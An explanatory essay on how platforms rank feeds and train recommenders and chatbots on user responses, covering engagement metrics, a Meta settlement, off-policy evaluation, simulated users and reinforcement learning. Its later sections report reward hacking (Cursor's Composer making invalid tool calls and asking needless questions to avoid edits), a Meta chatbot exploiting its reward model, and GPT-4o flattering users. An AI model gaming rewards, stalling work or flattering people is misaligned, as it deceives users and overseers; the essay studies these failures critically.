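Comments can also be a poor sign of a meaningful exchange, because people comment a lot when they are angry. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents. They also mention a press report that a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. X has had similar trouble with its reply predictor.

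### The case for engagement

Use fell substantially when companies tried feeds without engagement ranking. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Participants in the ranking workshop also reported lower retention that lasted for months or years.

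A drop in time spent could be a benefit if people regretted that time, but a drop in retention is harder to see as a benefit. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that companies use engagement mainly as a means to long-run retention, and that their leaders would give up a good deal of engagement to get more daily users. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, pursuing retention over engagement would be an improvement, because the considered self decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps coming back must be getting something from it.

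Retention indicates only a minimum level of benefit to users, though. In the table above, a user who gets a value of 1 from each visit comes back as reliably as one who gets 5, so users could lose most of the benefit before a company that tracked only visits noticed. Real people also open apps without thinking, which the model rules out.

Personalization can benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This was partly because the ordinary feeds' ranking formulas also contained terms that held back low-quality posts,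 so the result supports those terms as much as it supports ranking by engagement.

Engagement is a practical measure because every visit produces some, while few people answer surveys. Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, nearly everybody picks four or five. One platform at the workshop said its models' predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

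### Adding other signals

Most alternatives that platforms have tried keep engagement in the formula and add other measures. The workshop participants thought surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality were the most promising additions. Five of their seven platforms already used such surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, describes the practice as "far from pervasive" in the industry.

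For *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. A model that already used a person's recent behaviour predicted whether they would return the next day with 78% accuracy, and adding the person's answer raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth their time made no significant difference.

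A platform can't ask everybody about everything, so Meta trained a simple model to predict the answer from a person's behaviour and the features of the video. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 76% moved up in the ranking, and those below 38% moved down. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of content fell by 1.4%, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. (The paper gives the changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another.)

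The fall in complaints is more convincing than the gain of three sessions per 10,000. Bakhshi and colleagues list only significant changes, which don't include viewing time, so it is unclear whether the new ranking reduced it. They also acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value. A more basic limitation is that the question measures whether people expect to come back, and somebody with a habit they dislike could truthfully answer "very likely".

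In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook aimed more directly at quality by ranking political posts partly on whether people would call them worth their time. This cut views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook later trained a model on signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using its predictions raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and reduced what Facebook classed as viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

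Bridging means favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study found that comments with support from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality than those that only one side liked. Twitter used the same principle to choose which user-written corrections to show under a tweet, and people rated the chosen corrections as more helpful. A post that enrages one side is less likely to do well under bridging, but one that everybody finds mildly pleasant may still do well. Bridging also probably suits some subjects much better than others.

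Few companies have published how much engagement they lost by using these signals. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time slightly, and only at first. Compared with the 10–20% loss of time from chronological feeds, this suggests that a platform can correct for quite a lot before people use it much less. The published examples may well be the favourable ones, since a company has little reason to publicise a change that improved its feed but drove users away.

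It is even harder to show that any of these changes improves people's lives. The workshop participants reported that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but had no measurable effect on well-being. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 160,000 completed surveys in each arm. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. For example, a video about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

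### The agreement with the attorneys general

In August 2026 a group of US states took Meta to trial in California, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had hidden the risks from the public. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that the company was obsessed with gaining users and that young people had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. The two sides settled in the second week of the trial, and the settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true.

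The agreement with the 52 attorneys general provides for payments of up to about $18.59 billion, by Meta's figures. Press reports gave somewhat lower totals. About 30% of the money depends on what competitors do. In Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company explains that it will pay this part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each make a matching payment. Most of the terms last ten years and apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

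- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can lift only with a parent's permission
- no access to either app between midnight and 6 a.m. by default, though messaging still works
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- no visible counts of likes by default
- the option to turn off autoplay and to choose a feed without personalized recommendations

dpa-AFX's *Meta, 52 State Attorneys General Establish New Teen Online Safety Standard* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years, and that Meta will give a new research foundation data from consenting users. This data could help outsiders check claims about well-being that have so far come mostly from leaks and company statements.

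The defaults will probably matter far more than the options. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. At the trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break even though very few of them used it. Few teenagers are likely to seek out the non-personalized feed either, unless their parents require it. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false one and recommends optimizing for long-term value to the user instead.

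In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a prompt or a video that doesn't start by itself gives the considered self a chance to leave. A daily limit also ends sessions that the person would have been glad to continue. None of the measures Meta lists changes what the personalized feed optimizes for during the permitted two hours. In October, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits over the year, largely because of better recommendations, TheWrap reported.

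## Testing on logged data and simulated users

Whichever metric a company chooses, a live test takes days or weeks, and if the change is bad, some users get a worse product in the meantime. Companies therefore try to predict the result beforehand, either by reusing records of what people did with the old system or by testing the new system on a program that imitates users. If either method were accurate enough, a company could try changes to its feed almost as easily as AlphaZero tried moves.

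### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data gathered under an old one. The bandit test on Yahoo's front page was an easy case because Yahoo had picked the articles at random. Most logs come from systems that strongly favoured some items, and the inverse-propensity estimate corrects for this:

estimated reward = average of r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

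Here r is the recorded reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The two probabilities are the new and old policies' chances of taking the recorded action a for a person with history x.

Suppose a site showed article A on 900 of 1,000 visits and article B on the other 100. Readers clicked on A 45 times and on B 8 times. A new policy would show each article half the time, so a click on A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a click on B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted clicks add up to 65, which gives an estimated click rate of 6.5%, the average of A's 5% and B's 8%.

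The method works badly when the policies differ a lot. If the old policy showed an item with probability 0.001 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5, each record of that item gets a weight of 500. In 10,000 visits, the old policy would have shown it about ten times. If 5% of people click on it, there is about a 60% chance that the log contains no clicks on it, and the item then adds nothing to the estimate. The item should add 2.5 percentage points, but each click in a log of this size adds five.

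An item the old policy never showed has no records to reweight. If the new policy would show it on half of all visits, the estimate leaves out every click from those visits.

Engineers can cap the weights to reduce the noise. With a cap of 10, the rare item would contribute only 0.05 points on average instead of 2.5, so the estimate becomes steadier but badly undervalues the new policy. Other refinements distort the estimate less. *Δ-OPE* (2024) compares two policies by subtracting one estimate from the other, which cancels much of the noise if the policies mostly agree. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the best constant to subtract from every reward before weighting, and reports smaller errors than widely used alternatives. None of these methods can recover user responses that were never given.

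### YouTube's corrected recommender

The same correction can train a policy as well as evaluate one. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* how Google did this at YouTube, where the recommender had millions of videos to choose from. They considered realistic simulation unworkable and relied mostly on logs, many from other recommenders with very different policies.

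The training method REINFORCE raises the probability of a recommendation in proportion to the reward that followed it. Without a correction, it also favours whatever the old system showed most. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy chose the worst item ten times as often as the best. Uncorrected training leads to a policy that chooses each item in proportion to its value multiplied by its old probability. By that formula, the new policy would choose the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst, and the average reward would rise from 4 to 5.5. Corrected training leads to a policy that always chooses the best item.

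YouTube's logs did not contain the old policies' probabilities, so the engineers trained part of the network to estimate them from the recorded choices. Errors in these estimates distort the weights. If the network estimates a probability as 0.001 when it was 0.002, the weight is twice what it should be.

Sequences of recommendations are harder still, because the exact weight also multiplies in a ratio for every later choice. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight is 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which adds a slight bias but greatly reduces the noise.

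They also had to allow for YouTube showing several videos at once. If the system draws K videos and picks a particular one with probability p on each draw, they multiply the usual training step by

K(1 − p)^(K − 1)

For a page of ten, the multiplier is close to 10 when p is near zero. When p is 30%, the video already appears on 97% of pages, and the multiplier falls to 0.4. Training then stops promoting a video that nearly everybody will see anyway, which leaves room for others. Chen and colleagues report that this version produced significantly better recommendations in live experiments than the correction designed for single videos. Training on logs worked at a very large scale, but the engineers still needed live users to find out which correction was better.

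Exploration also required live users. Completely random recommendations would probably have included inappropriate videos, so the system kept the most promising videos on the page and drew the rest at random from other high-scoring candidates. This gave later training some data on videos the system would otherwise have shown less often.

Follow-up papers from the group added a model of users' responses in 2021 and a separate model for evaluating the policy's choices in 2022. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the off-policy correction over several steps to improve whole sessions. The policy is still trained only on recorded sessions, without an interactive environment.

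### Users made from language models

A simulated user can respond to an item that no real user has seen. Unlike a real person, it can also see two versions of a feed from the same starting point.

Unlike auctions, shoppers don't follow exact rules. Alibaba trained Virtual Taobao on shopping records to imitate customers. Google's RecSim instead let researchers specify how simulated users behave and how their interests change. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) cites several other early attempts, including PyRecGym.

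More recent simulators use a language model to predict what a person would do, given a description of the person and a web page. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary models do this badly. On recorded shopping sessions, GPT-4.1 predicted the exact next action only 21.5% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 did worse. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

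Researchers at Woven by Toyota trained a small model to do better in two steps. First, it learned to predict which page would follow an action. Then, for each choice a real person had made, it generated three plausible alternatives, observed their results, and explained why the person's choice suited that person better. Training on these explanations and choices raised accuracy from 37.3% with the first step alone to 51.5%. AlignUSER+, a version with a more elaborate memory and an extra check on each decision, reached 52.9%.

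AlignUSER+'s averages were much closer to real behaviour than its individual predictions were. It visited 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for real shoppers, and its purchase rate was within about two percentage points of theirs. That could be enough for an A/B test, which compares averages, but only if the simulated average also changes by the right amount when the recommendations change.

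Bougie and colleagues compared simulated users with 55 past A/B tests from a large food recommendation platform. They ran each recommendation strategy on the simulated users, estimated the average number of pages visited, and compared the estimates with the live results. AlignUSER+ had the highest rank correlation of the simulators they tried. They report that the correlation was positive but show its size only in a chart. Rank correlation measures only whether a simulator orders the results correctly, so it would not reveal that a simulator had predicted a 5% lift when the real lift was 0.5%.

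In another test, the simulated users preferred modern recommenders to random ones, as real people do. But companies usually need to make a finer comparison, such as whether a new model is 0.3% better than an already good one.

Simulating more users does not solve this problem. If the simulator overstates the lift by one percentage point, adding users makes the estimate more precise but does not remove that error. At the $6 to $8 per thousand interactions that Bougie and colleagues report, one interaction for each of the 15.7 million people in the earlier click test would cost roughly $100,000. Fewer would probably be enough, since each simulated user can see both versions.

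### Predicting experiments on a chatbot

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of live experiments on a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. Each new version of the assistant then wrote replies to a fixed set of 4,832 examples, and the classifier scored the replies. A formula combined the average score with three other facts known before the experiment to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

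The researchers fixed the formula, then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They counted a prediction only if its margin of error excluded zero.

| | Classifier alone | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 72 | 75 |
| Matched a significant live result | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result not significant | 17 | 17 |

The live tests showed 68 significant effects, so the formula missed ten. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real effects it found, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier alone.

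Much of this success came from information the engineers already had. Meta groups its models into tiers by capability, and one term in the formula recorded whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier than the old one. In the 35 comparisons between tiers, the formula predicted the direction correctly 33 times, whereas the classifier alone got it wrong 31 times. In the other 78, which were within a tier, F1 was 66.7% for the formula and 63.0% for the classifier, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet Meta mainly uses the formula to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts (the standing instructions given to the assistant), and most of those comparisons are within a tier.

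Li, Nath and colleagues also continued the conversations with a simulated user. On 130 comparisons, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but eight turns raised it only to 76.2%. Errors in the simulated replies may have accumulated, much as errors in MuZero's learned model may have limited the value of searching further ahead. In a larger set of comparisons, the gain from three turns was smaller and could have been zero.

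All the predictions predated the experiments, but the researchers chose how to analyse the predictions after seeing the outcomes. The data covers only experiments that Meta chose to run and complete, so it can't show how many good ideas the formula would have screened out. The researchers add that somebody may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it was not. They recommend using the formula to choose which ideas to test first, but never to decide what to launch.

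### Higher scores without a significant live gain

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender at the Chinese retailer JD.com, using the company's existing click predictor as the reward model. Their baseline method trained the recommender on a fixed mixture of two goals, predicting the product a person chose next and raising the reward model's score.

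The click score of its top ten suggestions rose by 21%. In a live test of about two weeks, however, page views rose by 0.09%, click-through rate fell by 0.09%, and time spent rose by 0.01%. None of these changes was significant. People saw and clicked on products from slightly more categories, and those changes were significant.

Xu and colleagues point out that a recommender's reward model learns only from people's responses to products they saw, so it can be unreliable for new or rarely shown ones. When the reward model re-ranked 50 candidates, it raised the product the person chose by only half a place on average. With 128 candidates, which included more unfamiliar products, it lowered the chosen product slightly.

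The reward model was much more helpful in some cases. Xu and colleagues' new method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only when the recommender is unsure about the right product and the reward model ranks that product well above unrelated ones. In the 50-candidate analysis, about 12% of cases met both conditions, and in those the reward model moved the right product up 23 places. In its own live test, AdaGRPO raised page views by 0.43% and click-through rate by 0.27%, both significant gains. The baseline's live test ran in different weeks against a different control group, so the results don't prove AdaGRPO is better than the baseline.

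### Why new policies are the hardest to simulate

A simulator learns from people's responses to what the old policy showed them. It can be very accurate for similar recommendations and still be wrong about different ones, because nothing in its training data would have corrected the error. More records from the old policy would mostly cover situations that the simulator already predicts well. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may behave unrealistically in situations that real people rarely reach.

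Optimization makes this worse because it favors options that the simulator overrates. Suppose there are 1,000 untried kinds of post, each with a true click rate of 4%, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by one percentage point in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 7.2%. A policy trained in the simulator would choose that kind of post, but its actual click rate would be 4%. Live A/B tests also produce exaggerated winners, but repeating a live test on new people exposes them, whereas rerunning the same simulator repeats the error.

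A company can keep the simulator close to its data by changing the policy a little at a time and collecting new responses after each change, but this requires live users at every step. Chen and colleagues thought such small steps unsuitable for YouTube, where videos and people's behaviour change so quickly that the policy has to change substantially too. Data also goes stale. At JD.com, extending the training data from one week to several months consistently made predictions worse.

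### What would show that simulated users are enough

Reproducing the results of past A/B tests is a useful start, but engineers designed the versions in those tests without trying to exploit the simulator. A much stronger test would train a policy through many rounds on simulated users alone, including on kinds of recommendations the old system never made. The developers would publish the lift they expected, then compare the policy with the current system on live users, keeping a holdout for several months to check retention.

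Testing a simulator would require comparing its predictions with live results for many policies, because a single live test is often too noisy to confirm a lift of 0.3%. If 100 policies had an average predicted lift of 0.3% and delivered about that much on average, the simulator would be good enough to replace most live tests of similar changes. It would also have to do better than simple rules, such as always preferring the more capable model.

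Bougie and colleagues did not train a policy against their predicted users, and neither did Li, Nath and colleagues. Xu and colleagues came closer, since their baseline learned partly from predicted clicks. Its predicted score rose by a large amount, but actual clicks did not increase significantly.

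## Language models trained on live user responses

JD.com's recommender could suggest only existing products. A language model can write something new for each person, which gives a company far more to choose from. If ten words are plausible at each of 20 positions in a short ad, there are 10²⁰ possible ads, too many to show each one to even one person. The company therefore needs a system that can use people's responses to some texts to predict which others will do well.

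A company can use each live response directly as a reward, or use past responses to train a reward model that then scores new text. It can also train the language model without live responses and involve users only in the final A/B test. Training pushes the text towards whatever raises the reward, while an A/B test only compares finished versions.

### Clicks as a guide to writing ads

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. The advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a new model for the tool.

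Meta started with Llama 2 Chat, a fairly small language model that could already write and follow instructions. Meta first trained it to imitate existing ads that a larger language model or contractors had rewritten, for example to be shorter or to pose a question. The resulting model could write text that looked like an ad, but its training contained little information about which ads people click on.

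Advertisers had already produced that information. Many of them had tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and audience. For each pair of texts, Meta labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the better one. It then trained a reward model to give every text a score r, so that text A beats text B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as likely as possible. The engineers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

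Companies commonly train chatbots in the same way, except that paid annotators pick the better of two answers. In Meta's version, thousands of Facebook users in effect rated each ad by clicking or not clicking. These ratings are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.1%, and 5,000 people see each, the better text will get fewer clicks about 28% of the time. A reward model can still learn from these comparisons because the errors partly cancel out over many pairs.

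In the last step, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and training made the high-scoring ads more likely. The full quantity to maximize was

score − β × (distance from a reference model) − α × (length of the text)

The distance term discourages odd wording that the reward model scores too highly. The engineers added the length term because training without it produced ads that were too long.

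In a ten-week live test starting in February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

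The test compared AdLlama only with the imitation model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do, or that clicks are a better reward than annotators' preferences. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations for about the same number of ads. This gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could explain part of the gain even if the average text was no better.

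Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions, which they considered too rare and noisy to use. They report no conversion results, but describe the extra clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow only if the extra clicks led to purchases about as often as other clicks did.

In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead used predicted conversions to train a model that writes ads for the Chinese search company Baidu. Their reward model estimates how likely a person who sees an ad is to click and then convert. In a live test, the actual rate of such conversions was 9.19% higher than with Baidu's older production model. A model trained only to imitate good ads raised the rate by 5.25% over the same older model, so training on rewards added about 3.7% on top of imitation. Wang and colleagues call their gain statistically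 significant but give no sample size or margin of error.

Ad quality fell when predicted conversions dominated the reward. A version of the model rewarded only for length and format had a predicted conversion rate of 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised this to 0.450%, but the ads became repetitive, and a score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The engineers then added rewards for variety and for these other qualities. In the final system, that score and the variety score both rose above 0.9, but the predicted conversion rate was only 0.203%, which erased about three-quarters of the predicted gain. The lost gain may have come from ads that would have worked by misleading people, or from ads that the reward model overrated. The published live results cover only the final system and the two baselines, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

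### A chatbot trained to be engaging

Unlike an ad, which gets one response, a chatbot conversation can go on for weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters invented by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbot is meant for social chat, and the team openly aimed to increase engagement. They started from Llama 3.1, a much larger model than AdLlama's, and developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

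The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, presumably days, in which a person engaged with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all, in units that Meta does not disclose.

The chatbot's main reward was the score from a preference model trained to predict annotators' choices. The annotators read conversations or chatted with the characters themselves, compared two possible replies, and picked the more engaging one. Meta used users' conversations as material for the annotators and as prompts for training. It also trained separate models on users' reactions to predict, for example, whether a person would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used these predictions to help select the best of several sample replies, then trained the chatbot to imitate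 the selected replies.

Finally, each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. Seven of the eight versions after launch improved engagement, with best lifts of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are very large compared with typical lifts in mature products, probably because the new chatbot had a lot of room for improvement. Some of the gain came from new features. Drawing pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and unprompted pictures contributed to a further 2.1%. A seven-day test also gives little evidence of whether people kept using the chatbot after the novelty wore off.

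Annotators' preferences went out of date quickly. A preference model trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted only 57% of annotators' choices in the next batch of recorded conversations, from October. For conversations in which the annotators themselves chatted, it predicted 50%, no better than chance. Training on the October data raised these figures to 72% and 64%. Prompts also went out of date. A model that Meta trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained on older prompts. The team therefore needed a steady supply of recent conversations, even though annotators provided the main reward.

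### How version 12 failed

Before each launch, the team calculated a win rate, how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. A rate of 50% means no improvement. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on prompts from users. Version 12 looked like the best yet, with a win rate of 70.7%, but in the live test breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

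Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis, but they alone can't explain the failure, since version 11 also used many and raised depth by 18.2%.

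The depth measure leaves out people who never use the chatbot, so it can fall because a new version attracts more occasional users. This is unlikely to explain the fall in version 12, because breadth hardly changed. The team now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and improved engagement again, but the limit is based mainly on one failure and may not suit other products.

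The chatbot sometimes kept an unwanted habit even when the reward model no longer rewarded it. In one experiment, the engineers deleted all emojis from each reply before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The conversations in the prompts already contained emojis, and language models tend to imitate the style of earlier messages.

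### Why users' reactions made a poor reward

Using people's reactions directly would be cheaper than paying annotators. In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation agreed well with the preference model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

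- People often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- People often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction favours flattery.
- Some activities get more positive reactions than others. A model can predict these reactions partly by recognizing romantic role-play or a request for a picture, without judging the reply.
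- A person's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, and the prediction gives it too much weight.

In each case, the prediction can be accurate without showing how much the reply contributed to the outcome. Bidding models have the same problem when they correctly predict that a regular customer will buy, and the advertiser then pays for an ad the customer did not need. The error does little harm when a company only compares similar versions of a chatbot, but much more when training selects for replies that exploit it.

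The reported results cover engagement, style, safety and general ability, but not whether talking to the characters left people better off. Some abilities declined, with version 7 solving 50.5% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Other changes were clearly useful, such as the fall in the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

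In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a search assistant for the Chinese social network RedNote on scores from fixed rules and from language models that act as judges. They left live user reactions out of the reward. Experts checked the judges' scores and settled difficult cases. The reward is the product of a reliability score and a usefulness score, so a useful but unreliable answer gets a low reward. The reliability score is a kind of geometric mean, so scores of 1, 1 and 0 on three reliability checks give about 0.21, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67.

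RedNote's users took part only at the end, in an A/B test. The share of answers that people spent time reading rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. A model can therefore improve results for live users without being trained on live rewards, although this approach depends on experts being able to recognize a good answer.

### Programmers as the source of reward

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses live responses much more directly. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these choices become a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

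0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on what the model might suggest next.

The training method uses the current model's own suggestions to estimate how to improve it, so the data becomes less suitable after every update. Cursor handles more than 400 million Tab requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step.

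The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 25. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected, which reduces distraction but doesn't provide many more useful edits.

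Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, which edits code and runs commands for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a company can simulate a computer more easily than the person using it. They therefore turn real users' responses into rewards, update the model, run automatic tests, and release the new version if it passes. Each cycle takes about five hours.

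In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies took 10.3% less time. The company gives no margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better measure than whether someone accepted it, because people can accept a bad edit and delete it later. But code can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug.

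### Two reward hacks at Cursor

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. It usually did receive one for attempting a task it was likely to fail. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

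In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. This looked more like good behaviour, since some questions are useful when a request is unclear. But part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so a risky edit could lower the reward while a question could not, and the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses that contained edits fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

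Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work, so they will object, and the company can treat the hack as a bug report. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

The condition in that last sentence assumes the problem is already solved, because a reward hack is possible only when the reward fails to capture what users want. Broken calls and needless questions probably annoyed users, but their annoyance did not change the reward enough to stop either habit. Engineers had to find and correct the flaws. Live use gave them a clear warning, since a sharp fall in editing is hard to overlook when customers are paying for edits. They could also have counted edits in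 a simulation, but a simulated user might not have shown the same pattern.

Rapid releases make the engineers' task harder. At one version every five hours, more than 30 could appear during a one-week A/B test, so Cursor has to rely heavily on automatic tests and monitoring. A proper test of its claim would leave a known flaw in the reward, check whether users' reactions corrected it without an engineer's help, and compare the result with the same flaw in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues report no such test. Their argument is much more plausible for hacks that get in users' way than for hacks that users enjoy.

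### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The company thought that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. As with the weights in X's ranking formula, giving thumbs ratings more weight can put a flattering answer ahead of a frank one even if people rate both the same as before.

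Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on some of its users, including one known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the test results. Complaints began immediately, and the company started to withdraw the update three days later.

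The A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH and that more of them returned, but OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy. Daily return favoured HH just as thumbs ratings did, even though it reflects more than a reaction to one answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

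The reason the public objected to a version that test users had preferred is less clear. Those who complained may have been an unusual minority. People in the test may also have taken the praise as a fair judgment of their ideas, whereas after the launch users could compare answers and see that everyone was getting similar praise. ChatGPT told one user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential.

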